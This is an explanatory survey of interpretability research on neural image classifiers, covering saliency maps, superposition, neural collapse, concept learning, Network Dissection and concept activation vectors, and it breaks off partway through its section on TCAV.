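# Interpreting the Concepts and Groupings Learned by Neural Classifiers

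## Labels, features and circuits in a trained classifier

A neural classifier is a program with adjustable numerical weights that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of labels. People choose the labels and supply examples of each, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match most of the examples. Nobody specifies which properties of the input the network should use. It forms its own intermediate categories, which interpretability researchers try to identify. Their findings could help determine whether a classifier relies on patterns its makers never intended, and could help someone it has misclassified show where the mistake lies.

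### One image, from pixels to label

A convolutional network is a common type of image classifier. It receives a photograph, such as one of a Siberian husky, as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The grid passes through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers in a small patch of the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative (a rule called ReLU). This output is the unit's activation. Because the network applies the same weights at every position, each unit produces a map of activations, which are high wherever the patch matches the weights.

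At each position, a layer produces a vector, which is a list of activations with one per unit. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) takes this vector as its basic object of analysis. Vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and mixes information among them, produce a comparable vector for each patch, so most of the same terms apply.

In early layers the units respond to simple things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, report on thousands of hours spent studying single units, mostly in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They found curve detectors near the input and, further up, units for floppy ears, wheels and dog heads. The last layer has one output per label. Each output is a score, a weighted sum of the activations just below it:

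$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight from that unit to label $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates every score and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. Suppose there are only three labels, with scores of 5 for "husky", 4 for "malamute" and 0 for "transverse flute". The softmax gives about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and the classifier returns "husky", which is usually all a user sees.

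### Three things called categories

The people who assembled the dataset chose its labels, including separate ones for huskies and malamutes. The network can learn to predict these labels but cannot change them.

Features are properties of the input that a unit or combination of units responds to, such as fur, a snout or a curve at a certain angle. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) calls the concepts that appear in hidden layers emergent because no one built them in and they do not correspond to the labels. In a classifier of cats, dogs and cows, fur and paws would help with more than one label, while horns would count in favor of only "cow". He also discusses a scene classifier in which researchers found a unit for airplanes, although the labels included "hangar" and "airfield" but not "airplane". Räz distinguishes a concept's extension (the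 things that fall under it) from its meaning, which includes relations such as cats usually having fur and four legs. Training supplies only extensions, in the form of labelled instances, but he takes the shared features as evidence that networks also pick up some of these relations.

A classifier groups whole inputs when it represents them similarly, and any such group is a learned category, whether or not people have a name for it. Some groups span several classes. If huskies and malamutes produce similar activations and flutes do not, the network has grouped the two breeds, even if the labels don't. Other groups divide what people would count as one kind. Olah and colleagues traced a pathway in InceptionV1 for dog heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The two run side by side through three layers, each inhibiting the other, until later units respond to both. The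 labels don't require this division, and a detector that ignored the arrangement of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

A dispute may concern one of these senses and not another. Someone may accept the label "husky" but object to a network that relies on snow in the background to assign it. Someone else may find the features sensible but think the labels separate the classes in the wrong place.

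Researchers disagree about whether a feature has to be something people can name. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reject that requirement because a network might detect some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit, and admit that this is slightly circular. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for concepts with no natural human description but reserve the word "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret. The wider usage is safer here, since the narrower one requires assuming that people can recognise whatever concepts the network has formed.

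### What a heatmap leaves open

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier's output is a heatmap, or saliency map. The simplest kind measures how much the score for a chosen label would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the sensitive pixels brightly. On the husky photograph, the dog's face might be bright. This would show where in the image the evidence lies, but not whether the network has recognised a husky's face.

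*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one picture of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Among other things, Rudin criticizes the habit of publishing only the map for the correct label, because it hides from readers that a wrong label might have produced an equally convincing map.

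A classifier can use different features from the same region of an image. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show three faces that a classifier sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. The heatmaps highlight the eyes in all three. To learn more, they had to identify the units that contributed most to each result and collect images in which those units mattered. These images pointed to large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs and a large nose for the oldest face. Similarly, their heatmap for a bird, a Northern Flicker, highlights a black eye and a red stripe but doesn't show whether colour or shape made the difference.

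Without a stated comparison, a viewer also has to guess which question a saliency map's bright pixels answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates the breed-level question "Why husky?" from the broader "Why dog?", and both from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may answer the last question well without explaining why the image shows a dog and not a cat.

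Early tests on people fit this diagnosis. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether a network relied more on the image or on its caption. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Results were somewhat better in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), where the maps helped participants notice some of the image features that mattered to the network but gave very limited help in predicting its output on new images. Heatmaps are still useful for showing which part of an image a classifier ignores, as Rudin grants. For example, a map may be dark on the dog and bright on the snow.

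### Units, directions and superposition

To find out what the network detected in the bright region, one has to look at activations. Single units are the obvious place to start, but only some of them have clear meanings. One late unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these might share some subtle property, Olah and colleagues generated artificial images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no apparent common feature.

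A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated properties. The dog-head unit that responds to left-facing and right-facing heads is different, because the two orientations are related. People make that judgement, and Barez and colleagues write that the properties *appear* unrelated from a human perspective. Polysemantic units also make it harder to trace which properties depend on which others. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

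Researchers therefore often study directions instead of single units. A direction is a weighted combination of units, treated as one axis of the space of possible activations. Its value is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its weight. A single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the architecture fixes the unit axes while training fixes the feature directions, and the two need not match.

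One reason features and units don't always match is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, along overlapping directions. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector, a unit that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs.

Three features and two units are enough to show how it works. Call the features wheel, snout and feather, and give each a direction of length 1 in the plane of the two units, with 120 degrees between any two:

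$$w_{\text{wheel}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_{\text{snout}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_{\text{feather}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The activations of the two units are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. They can be negative in this toy layer because ReLU is applied only after the readout.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Wheel reading | Snout reading | Feather reading |
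|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| snout | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| feather | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| wheel and snout | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the result is exact. When two features are present, each reduces the other's reading to 0.5. When all three are present at full strength, they cancel and every reading is 0. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change the activations, so a half-strength wheel produces the same activations as a full-strength wheel with a half-strength snout and feather.

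Unit 1 responds to all three features, positively to the wheel and negatively to the others. Its exact values depend on the triangle's orientation, which is arbitrary. Rotating the triangle by 90 degrees changes unit 1's responses to 0 for the wheel and −0.87 and 0.87 for the others, but leaves every reading in the last three columns unchanged. In layers where ReLU acts on each unit separately, the axes do matter, and training puts some pressure on features to align with them, but Elhage and colleagues stress that features may not align.

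The scheme works well when features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in one image in a hundred, only about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all images, that share rises to four in seven. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two units and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, in two opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had units, because without it even a negative reading such as −0.5 counts as an error.

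A shared unit is therefore poor evidence of a shared category. In the toy networks, features that never occur together tended to take opposite directions, while features that always occur together took directions at right angles if there was room. Olah and colleagues similarly explain why InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over dog units. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately. The shared units do not show that InceptionV1 groups cars and dogs into one category.

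How far this holds for real classifiers is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises from their toy networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They cite a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that units can become polysemantic even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own, so a polysemantic unit does not prove superposition. Images add another difficulty. Text comes in discrete pieces, but Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that an image is a continuous signal with no ready-made parts on which to anchor a feature. They work with directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

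### From features to circuits

A circuit is a subset of the network's components or connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, the wheel and window features, the car detector above them and the weights connecting them form a small circuit. The paired pathways for dog heads are a larger one that spans four layers.

Feature-level questions concern what a layer represents, such as whether it has a direction for wheels and whether that direction also responds to anything else. Circuit-level questions concern how the network computes a feature from earlier ones and how later layers use it. Answering a feature-level question doesn't answer the circuit-level one, because a property can be readable from a layer's activations even when the label hardly depends on it. If someone suspects that a classifier uses snow to recognise huskies, finding a snow direction is a reason to investigate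 further, but making the case also requires evidence that the "husky" score changes when the activation along that direction changes. Olah and colleagues value circuits because they make such claims testable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights do. However, each claim covers only a tiny part of the network, a limitation that methods for finding circuits automatically aim to reduce.

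A correct explanation may still not be useful to people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asks whether more correct explanations improve human understanding, and notes that researchers mostly score explanations by computation, while user studies are less common and give mixed results. Contesting a classification means giving reasons to change it or the category behind it, and an accurate account of a circuit is little help with this to a person who cannot recognise the features in it.

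The evidence starts with theory about how training groups classes, then observations of units and directions, interventions on them, and tests on networks where the right answer is known. After these come experiments on people, reports of disputes over classifiers in use, and legal and philosophical analysis of what a challenge requires.

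## Theory of how training groups classes and when a network has a concept

When a network groups huskies with malamutes and not with flutes, the grouping cannot come from the labels, because they mark the three only as different classes. Mathematical work on simplified networks suggests where the grouping comes from and how long it lasts. Philosophers disagree about whether such a grouping amounts to having a concept.

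### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the learning process exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, because the product of weight matrices is another matrix. Stacking still changes how the network learns, because the adjustment to each layer depends on the current weights in the others.

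Their networks receive an item and learn to output its properties. Take a dataset close to their own example, with four items that appear equally often: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property to itself (flying, swimming, bark or petals). A singular value decomposition breaks this table of items and properties into independent distinctions. One of them links the contrast between animals and plants to the contrast between moving and having roots. Its singular value $s$ measures how much of the table it accounts for. If $a$ is the strength with which a network with two layers of weights has learned a distinction so far, and $b$ the strength in a network with one layer, then

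$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a), \qquad \tau\,\frac{db}{dt} = s-b$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Both strengths stop growing when they reach $s$. In the deep network, however, growth is proportional to the strength already there. A distinction that starts near zero stays there for a while and then rises steeply, and it rises sooner if its singular value is large. The time to learn it is roughly $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the starting strength. For one layer the time is $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$, which hardly depends on $s$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and time in units of $\tau$, the four items give:

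| Distinction | Singular value | Time, two layers | Time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 1.32 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| animal or plant | 0.87 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| canary or salmon | 0.50 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| oak or rose | 0.50 | 7.8 | 3.9 |

The deep network learns to separate animals from plants well before it learns to separate the canary from the salmon, a pattern Saxe and colleagues call progressive differentiation. Partway through training, it makes mistakes that nothing in the data supports. If the stages were completely separate, its output for "the salmon can fly" would rise to a quarter as it learned what the four items share, then to a half as it learned to tell animals from plants, because one of the two animals flies. The output would return to zero only once the network learned to tell the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare these mistakes to young children's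 belief that worms have bones.

They also work out when a network picks up a category that nobody has named. Suppose $K_o$ items tend to share $K_f$ features, in a dataset of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features. Each of these features occurs with probability $p$ inside the group and $q$ elsewhere. The network learns the category only if its coherence

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

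exceeds 1. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$ the first fraction is exactly 1. In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a group of 40 items sharing 40 features then has a coherence of 1.26, and the network learns it. A group of 30 sharing 30 has a coherence of 0.71 and leaves no trace. So a subgroup can be perfectly real and still be too small, or too weakly marked, for this kind of network to form a category for it.

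The exact results assume a linear network, small initial weights and uncorrelated inputs, although Saxe and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual items last. A more serious limitation here is that the hierarchy in their data comes from the targets, since the canary and the salmon share some of the right answers. In an ordinary image classifier, "husky" and "malamute" share none, so any similar order of learning would have to come from similarities among the photographs.

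### Neural collapse

Late in training, the labels have the opposite effect. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) examines what happens when training continues after a network already classifies every training example correctly. In the layer just below the scores, the activations for each class converge on their class mean until almost no variation within the class is left. Meanwhile, the class means move into an arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame, in which the angle between every pair of vectors is the same (*A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, 2023).

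The angle follows from a short calculation. Take $C$ classes with equally many examples and measure each class mean $\mu_k$ from the overall average, so that the means sum to zero. If they all have length $r$ and every pair has cosine $c$, then

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k \mu_k \Big\rVert^2 = C r^2 + C(C-1)\,r^2 c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With three classes, the cosine is −1/2, and the means form the same 120-degree triangle as the wheel, snout and feather directions in the superposition example. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, including cat, dog and truck, so the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. After complete collapse, any two class means lie $1.49r$ apart, so the cat mean is exactly as far from the dog mean as from the truck mean.

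The weights of the last layer settle into the same arrangement as the class means. If each label's weights point along its class mean, a photograph lying exactly on the cat mean gets its highest score for "cat" and equal scores for the other nine labels. So if a cat photograph scores higher for "dog" than for "truck", the difference must come from how that photograph departs from the cat mean.

The usual mathematical explanation treats the last-layer activations of each training example as free variables that training can set to any value. Under a range of conditions, the best solution to this simplified problem is collapsed. The argument does not depend on the photographs, so it should apply equally well to meaningless labels, and an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with random labels supports this. Tight, well-separated clusters therefore show that the network has fitted the labels, but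 they are no evidence that a label picks out a real kind of thing.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that neural collapse is a matter of degree in practice, and that its signs appear before training error reaches zero and strengthen from there. Hui and colleagues find that the collapse does not extend from training images to new ones, while Galanti and colleagues find that it does. The geometry applies to the last layer, so earlier layers may still place images of cats near images of dogs.

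### Fine structure that survives the labels

Even the last layer of a network can preserve differences between classes that share a training label. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18, a common type of network, on the five coarse labels until its last-layer representations collapsed into five clusters, as expected. Each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes and were still present after 1,000 passes through the training data.

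To measure how much information remained, they flattened each coarse cluster into two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and used an algorithm to split it in two. They then trained a new linear classifier on the same activations, using the ten resulting groups as labels. It reached 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They helped the procedure by specifying that each cluster had two parts, and by trying every mapping of groups to class names and keeping the best. The task would have been harder for someone who did not know that the "airplane and dog" label had two halves.

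In a companion experiment, each class was split at random into two, making twenty labels. Early in training, the network formed ten clusters based on similarities between the photographs, and it later separated these into twenty. The two halves of each original class still stayed somewhat closer together than other pairs. The photographs therefore shape the groupings before the labels do, and neither influence completely erases the other.

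The main experiment paired classes that are easy to tell apart, such as airplanes and dogs. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the twenty official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which each combine five similar classes. The subclasses separated less consistently there. Within one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together, apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. When the researchers merged the same hundred classes at random, the subclasses separated much better. This is a problem for recovering lost subgroups, because sensible labels are most likely to hide distinctions between similar things, which are the hardest to recover. The effect also depends on the network's architecture. Yang and colleagues saw it in ResNet and DenseNet but not in the older VGG.

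None of this shows that the network uses the finer clusters. It gives airplanes and dogs the same label, so its output may not depend on the small differences between their representations. Whether the network has kept the concept "dog" or has merely not discarded the information depends on what having a concept requires.

### Concepts as sets of examples

An undemanding account of when a network has a concept treats the concept as the set of things that fall under it. López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, defines a unit's category as the set of images that push its activation above some threshold. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, build a mathematical theory on the same idea. They treat a human concept as one set of points in activation space and the region where a sparse autoencoder latent is active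 as another. Learning a concept then means making the two sets match. In the simplest type of autoencoder, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and a group of latents marks out the region where all of them are active.

They distinguish three grades of learning, which a single activation can illustrate. Suppose the activation tracks a dog's size, and in the available data its value is between 1 and 2 for small dogs, between 4 and 5 for medium dogs, and between 7 and 8 for large dogs.

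- Detection requires only that the region cover the concept. A latent active above 3 detects medium dogs, because it is active for every one of them, although it is active for large dogs too.
- Separation also requires the region to exclude every other example in the data. Adding a latent that is active below 6 achieves this, since only medium dogs activate both. A new dog at 3.2 would activate both as well.
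- Approximation requires the region to fit the concept even where there are no data. The two thresholds must close in on 4 and 5, so that the dog at 3.2 falls outside.

The example also shows the geometric conditions that Zhang and colleagues prove. One latent can separate a concept only if the convex hull of its examples (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them) does not overlap the convex hull of everything else. Medium dogs fail this test because other dogs lie on both sides of them. A group of latents can separate a concept as long as no other example falls inside the concept's hull, so medium dogs pass. The concept "small or large dog" still fails because its hull stretches from 1 to 8 and includes the medium dogs. Latents can approximate a concept to any desired accuracy only if the concept is convex. However, these limits apply only if joint activation is all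 that counts. A later layer can respond when either of two latents is active, much as InceptionV1 has units that respond to dog heads facing either way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on autoencoders trained on synthetic clusters of points in a plane. They scored how well each region matched a concept by F1, which is 1 when the region contains all of the concept and nothing else. For one cluster surrounded by others, the best single latent scored 0.41 and a group of four scored 0.85. Forcing a fifth latent into that group cut off most of the cluster, and the score dropped to 0.09.

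They also checked whether the match works in both directions. Starting from a concept, they found the latents that fitted it best, then looked up which concept those latents fitted best. In dictionaries with twice as many latents as input dimensions, this led to a different concept 69% of the time. With 64 times as many, the figure fell to 10%, but it was still between 20% and 31% for concepts that overlapped. Real concepts often overlap, as "dog" and "snow" do in photographs of huskies, so finding a latent that fits "snow" well doesn't show that "snow" is the best name for it.

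The choice of score matters for small groups. If error is the share of all points on the wrong side of a region's boundary, a region that entirely misses a concept covering 1% of the data has an error of just 0.01. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for this reason. A deeper limitation is their assumption that every data point belongs to at least one of a finite list of human concepts. This makes theorems easier to prove, but it also makes it hard to account for a learned category that has no human name.

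### Doubts about reading human concepts into a network

López-Rubio bases the optimistic case on scene classifiers like the one with the airplane unit, which also develop units for chairs, tables and trees. Since these networks process no language, he concludes that the categories are part of the structure of the images and that people only supplied the words. The best support comes from networks that generate images, where activating the unit for an object adds that object to the picture in a way that fits its surroundings. For example, the network will often not add a door to the sky.

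Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, thinks that such claims go beyond the evidence. He says that a part of a network represents a concept if, first, it is active when instances of the concept are present and, second, removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. A set-based account covers only the first condition. The dog clusters in the airplane-and-dog network easily meet that condition, but nobody has shown that they meet the second.

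Freiesleben finds evidence both for and against the claim that networks learn human concepts. A network could tell sweaters from shoes by their shape, by cues people also use (pleats or laces), by a typical sweater texture that people ignore, or by an accident of the dataset such as the background. High accuracy is consistent with all of these strategies. Features that transfer well to new tasks can't all be accidents, but they need not be features that people use. He speculates that there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

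He is most sceptical about single units. Researchers had matched as many as 37 units of one network to "airplane", and he expects that removing all 37 would only slightly harm its recognition of airplanes. He bases this prediction on weak effects elsewhere, and running the experiment would test it. A weak effect from removing one unit is harder to interpret, because it would also occur in a network that spread "airplane" over dozens of units. His objection therefore has less force against directions and groups of units, though his two conditions apply to them too. He says he would change his mind about units if there were a network in which they are active for human concepts and removing them destroys the concept's role.

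Räz raises a problem that arises even earlier, when researchers identify concepts through sets of examples, because a set of examples fits many meanings. Where people see a plane, a network might detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Automatic matching makes this worse because it can choose only from a fixed list of concepts, and the best candidate on the list may still be wrong. Philosophers of science call this the argument from a bad lot. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a region that separates planes from everything else in the data may separate shiny tubes equally well, and only approximation, which includes cases outside the data, could distinguish the two. A first test could use photographs of matt-painted planes and polished pipes.

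Räz proposes two remedies: looking for the same concept with methods that fail in different ways, so that agreement between them is unlikely to be a shared mistake, and building synthetic datasets whose intermediate concepts are known in advance. He adds that concepts may not be separable from one another. Languages with more colour words divide the whole range of colours differently, and he suggests by analogy that what one learned concept covers depends on all the others and on the network's capacity. If that is right, adding a label to a classifier could shift categories that seem unrelated to it. He admits that methods for studying this are mostly lacking.

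A network might pass both of Freiesleben's tests and still lack the concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, accepts that networks contain structures that function as concepts, but only within a limited set of tasks. He calls these functional concept proxies. In an image generator studied by Bau and colleagues, switching off the "tree" units removed trees from the pictures, as expected if those units carried the concept. But the same research found units that added meaningless smudges to images, and Boge doubts that a system that links bedrooms to greyish-violet smudges understands bedrooms. He considers the reply that the system simply has an odd extra concept, but finds it contrived. His definition is deliberately loose. He grants that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", but finds networks special because they develop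 proxies that nobody built in. To tell a proxy from a concept, researchers would have to change the task and see whether the structure still serves the same function.

### Features that people cannot recognise

All of these doubts concern features that at least look familiar, but some features do not. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people could see no difference. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that at least some of these invisible patterns carry real information about the labels, whereas many had taken the panda result as proof that networks rely on random quirks of their training data. Networks trained only on images altered in this way classified ordinary photographs well. When the researchers removed the fragile features from the training data, the networks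 became harder to fool but less accurate.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks what kind of information predictive features carry. A feature that predicts the label is not noise, but it may still be an artefact created by the processing. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but the shape of the flare was not in the scene. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump (the Gibbs phenomenon). The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Features inside a network could be useful and misleading in the same way.

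It is equally possible that a feature is real but people can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks drab to people may look vivid to the birds because they detect a contrast that people can't. Buckner therefore holds that people's failure to recognise a feature doesn't show whether it is real, and he suggests three kinds of evidence that might.

- Origins: if a feature appears only under certain design choices, it is probably an artefact. Researchers traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to one such setting and could then reduce them.
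- Agreement: if very different learning methods find the same feature in the same data, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them.
- Control: if changing the feature in the world changes the outcome as expected, it is more than a by-product of the processing. He allows that this may be too strict for some sciences.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they all learn from the same photographs. Snow behind huskies would pass the agreement test because any good learner would find it. The pattern would be real rather than an artefact, but it would still be a shortcut. Buckner's tests can establish that a feature exists in the world and is not a product of the network, but whether it should be part of a label's definition depends on what the label is for.

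Boge's Actually Smart Hans problem concerns networks that succeed through features that generalise to new data but for which no human has a concept. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Researchers use the horse's name for networks that succeed through features that fail on new data. Boge's examples come from science. AlphaFold2, which is not a classifier, predicted protein shapes to within experimental accuracy in two-thirds of the test cases in a 2020 contest. A staff member of the protein-folding project Foldit had remarked of AlphaFold that better prediction had not directly increased understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

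For a classifier, the problem would mean that a label is reliable for a reason nobody can state. To show that a given network is in this position, researchers would need to find that it stays accurate on data from new sources, where a shortcut should stop working, and that serious attempts to name the feature keep failing. Experiments can settle whether the accuracy holds, but they cannot show that people will never understand the feature, because people can acquire new concepts, sometimes by studying what a network has learned.

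## Matching units and directions to concepts that people name

Many interpretability methods start with concepts that people already have, such as "wheel" or "striped", and search the network for units or directions that match. The results come with names, so people can read them straight away, but these methods easily miss a concept that nobody thought to include.

### Network Dissection

Researchers used to name units by looking at the images that activated them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this by scoring each unit as if its job were to outline one kind of thing in a photograph. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, whose labels cover more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. The procedure has four steps:

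1. Record the unit's activation map for every image, and set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These form the unit's mask, $M_k$.
3. Compare this mask with the labelled mask $L_c$ for each concept. The score, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, with both counts totalled over the images:

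$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

4. Accept a match if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the highest.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the masks for "wheel" cover 2,000, and 600 pixels are in both. Together the masks cover 1,000 + 2,000 − 600 = 2,400 pixels, so the score is 600/2,400 = 0.25, well above the cut-off. An overlap of 116 pixels would also have passed, although 88% of the unit's mask would then lie outside any wheel. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing networks than for identifying what one unit means.

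The 0.5% threshold also limits how high a unit can score on common concepts. If a concept covers a tenth of all pixels, a unit that responds only to that concept can score at most 0.05, and if the concept covers more than an eighth, no unit can pass.

Bau and colleagues checked the names by showing raters 15 images for each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise scenes. They counted only units that people could name. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, because Broden had few suitable words for what those units detected, and 82% of the names written by people.

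Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random combinations of units do, since earlier work had found both equally easy to interpret. They applied a random rotation to the 256 axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This loses no information, because a later layer can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Nameable concepts therefore tend to line up with units in this network, though others may lie along directions that no single unit matches.

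### Larger vocabularies

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit cannot score well on a concept that is missing from Broden. The unit may instead receive the nearest available name, which is the "bad lot" problem that Räz describes. For example, the method labeled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", a broader description that would also fit a window blind.

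Later methods enlarged the vocabulary of concepts. Mu and Andreas allowed logical combinations such as "cat OR dog", which suit polysemantic units better than single concepts do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a segmentation model to outline objects instead of relying on hand-drawn masks for every image, but the model could outline only the concepts in its training data.

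*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does not need masks. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and text into vectors, producing similar vectors for an image and its caption. With CLIP, the method scores how well each image in a collection matches each of 20,000 common English words. It also records the unit's average activation on each image, then picks the word whose scores across the images best match those activations. Plain cosine similarity worked poorly for this comparison, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng preferred a measure that emphasises strongly activating images and penalises words that match almost any image.

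One test of the method used last-layer units, where the right name is the label itself. For a scene classifier, the method found the exact label for 58% of the units whose labels appear in Broden, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the similarity between the chosen name and the true label (1 means identical) was 0.99 with the ImageNet labels as the vocabulary, 0.79 with the 20,000 words, and 0.74 with Broden's concepts. The quality of the names therefore still depends heavily on the vocabulary. Last-layer units are an easy test because training forces each one to match a label. People judged the names of 500 randomly chosen units and found about two-thirds to be a good match.

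CLIP-Dissect also loses information about location because it compares words with whole images. If huskies and snow usually appear together, a unit that responds to snow and one that responds to huskies could get the same name.

### Concept vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV lets users supply their own concept and represents it as a direction instead of a unit. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, records the activations for both at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector $v$ is at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped examples.

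She then takes each zebra photograph $x$ and calculates how fast the "zebra" score rises as the activations move along $v$. This is the sensitivity $S(x)$. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it is positive:

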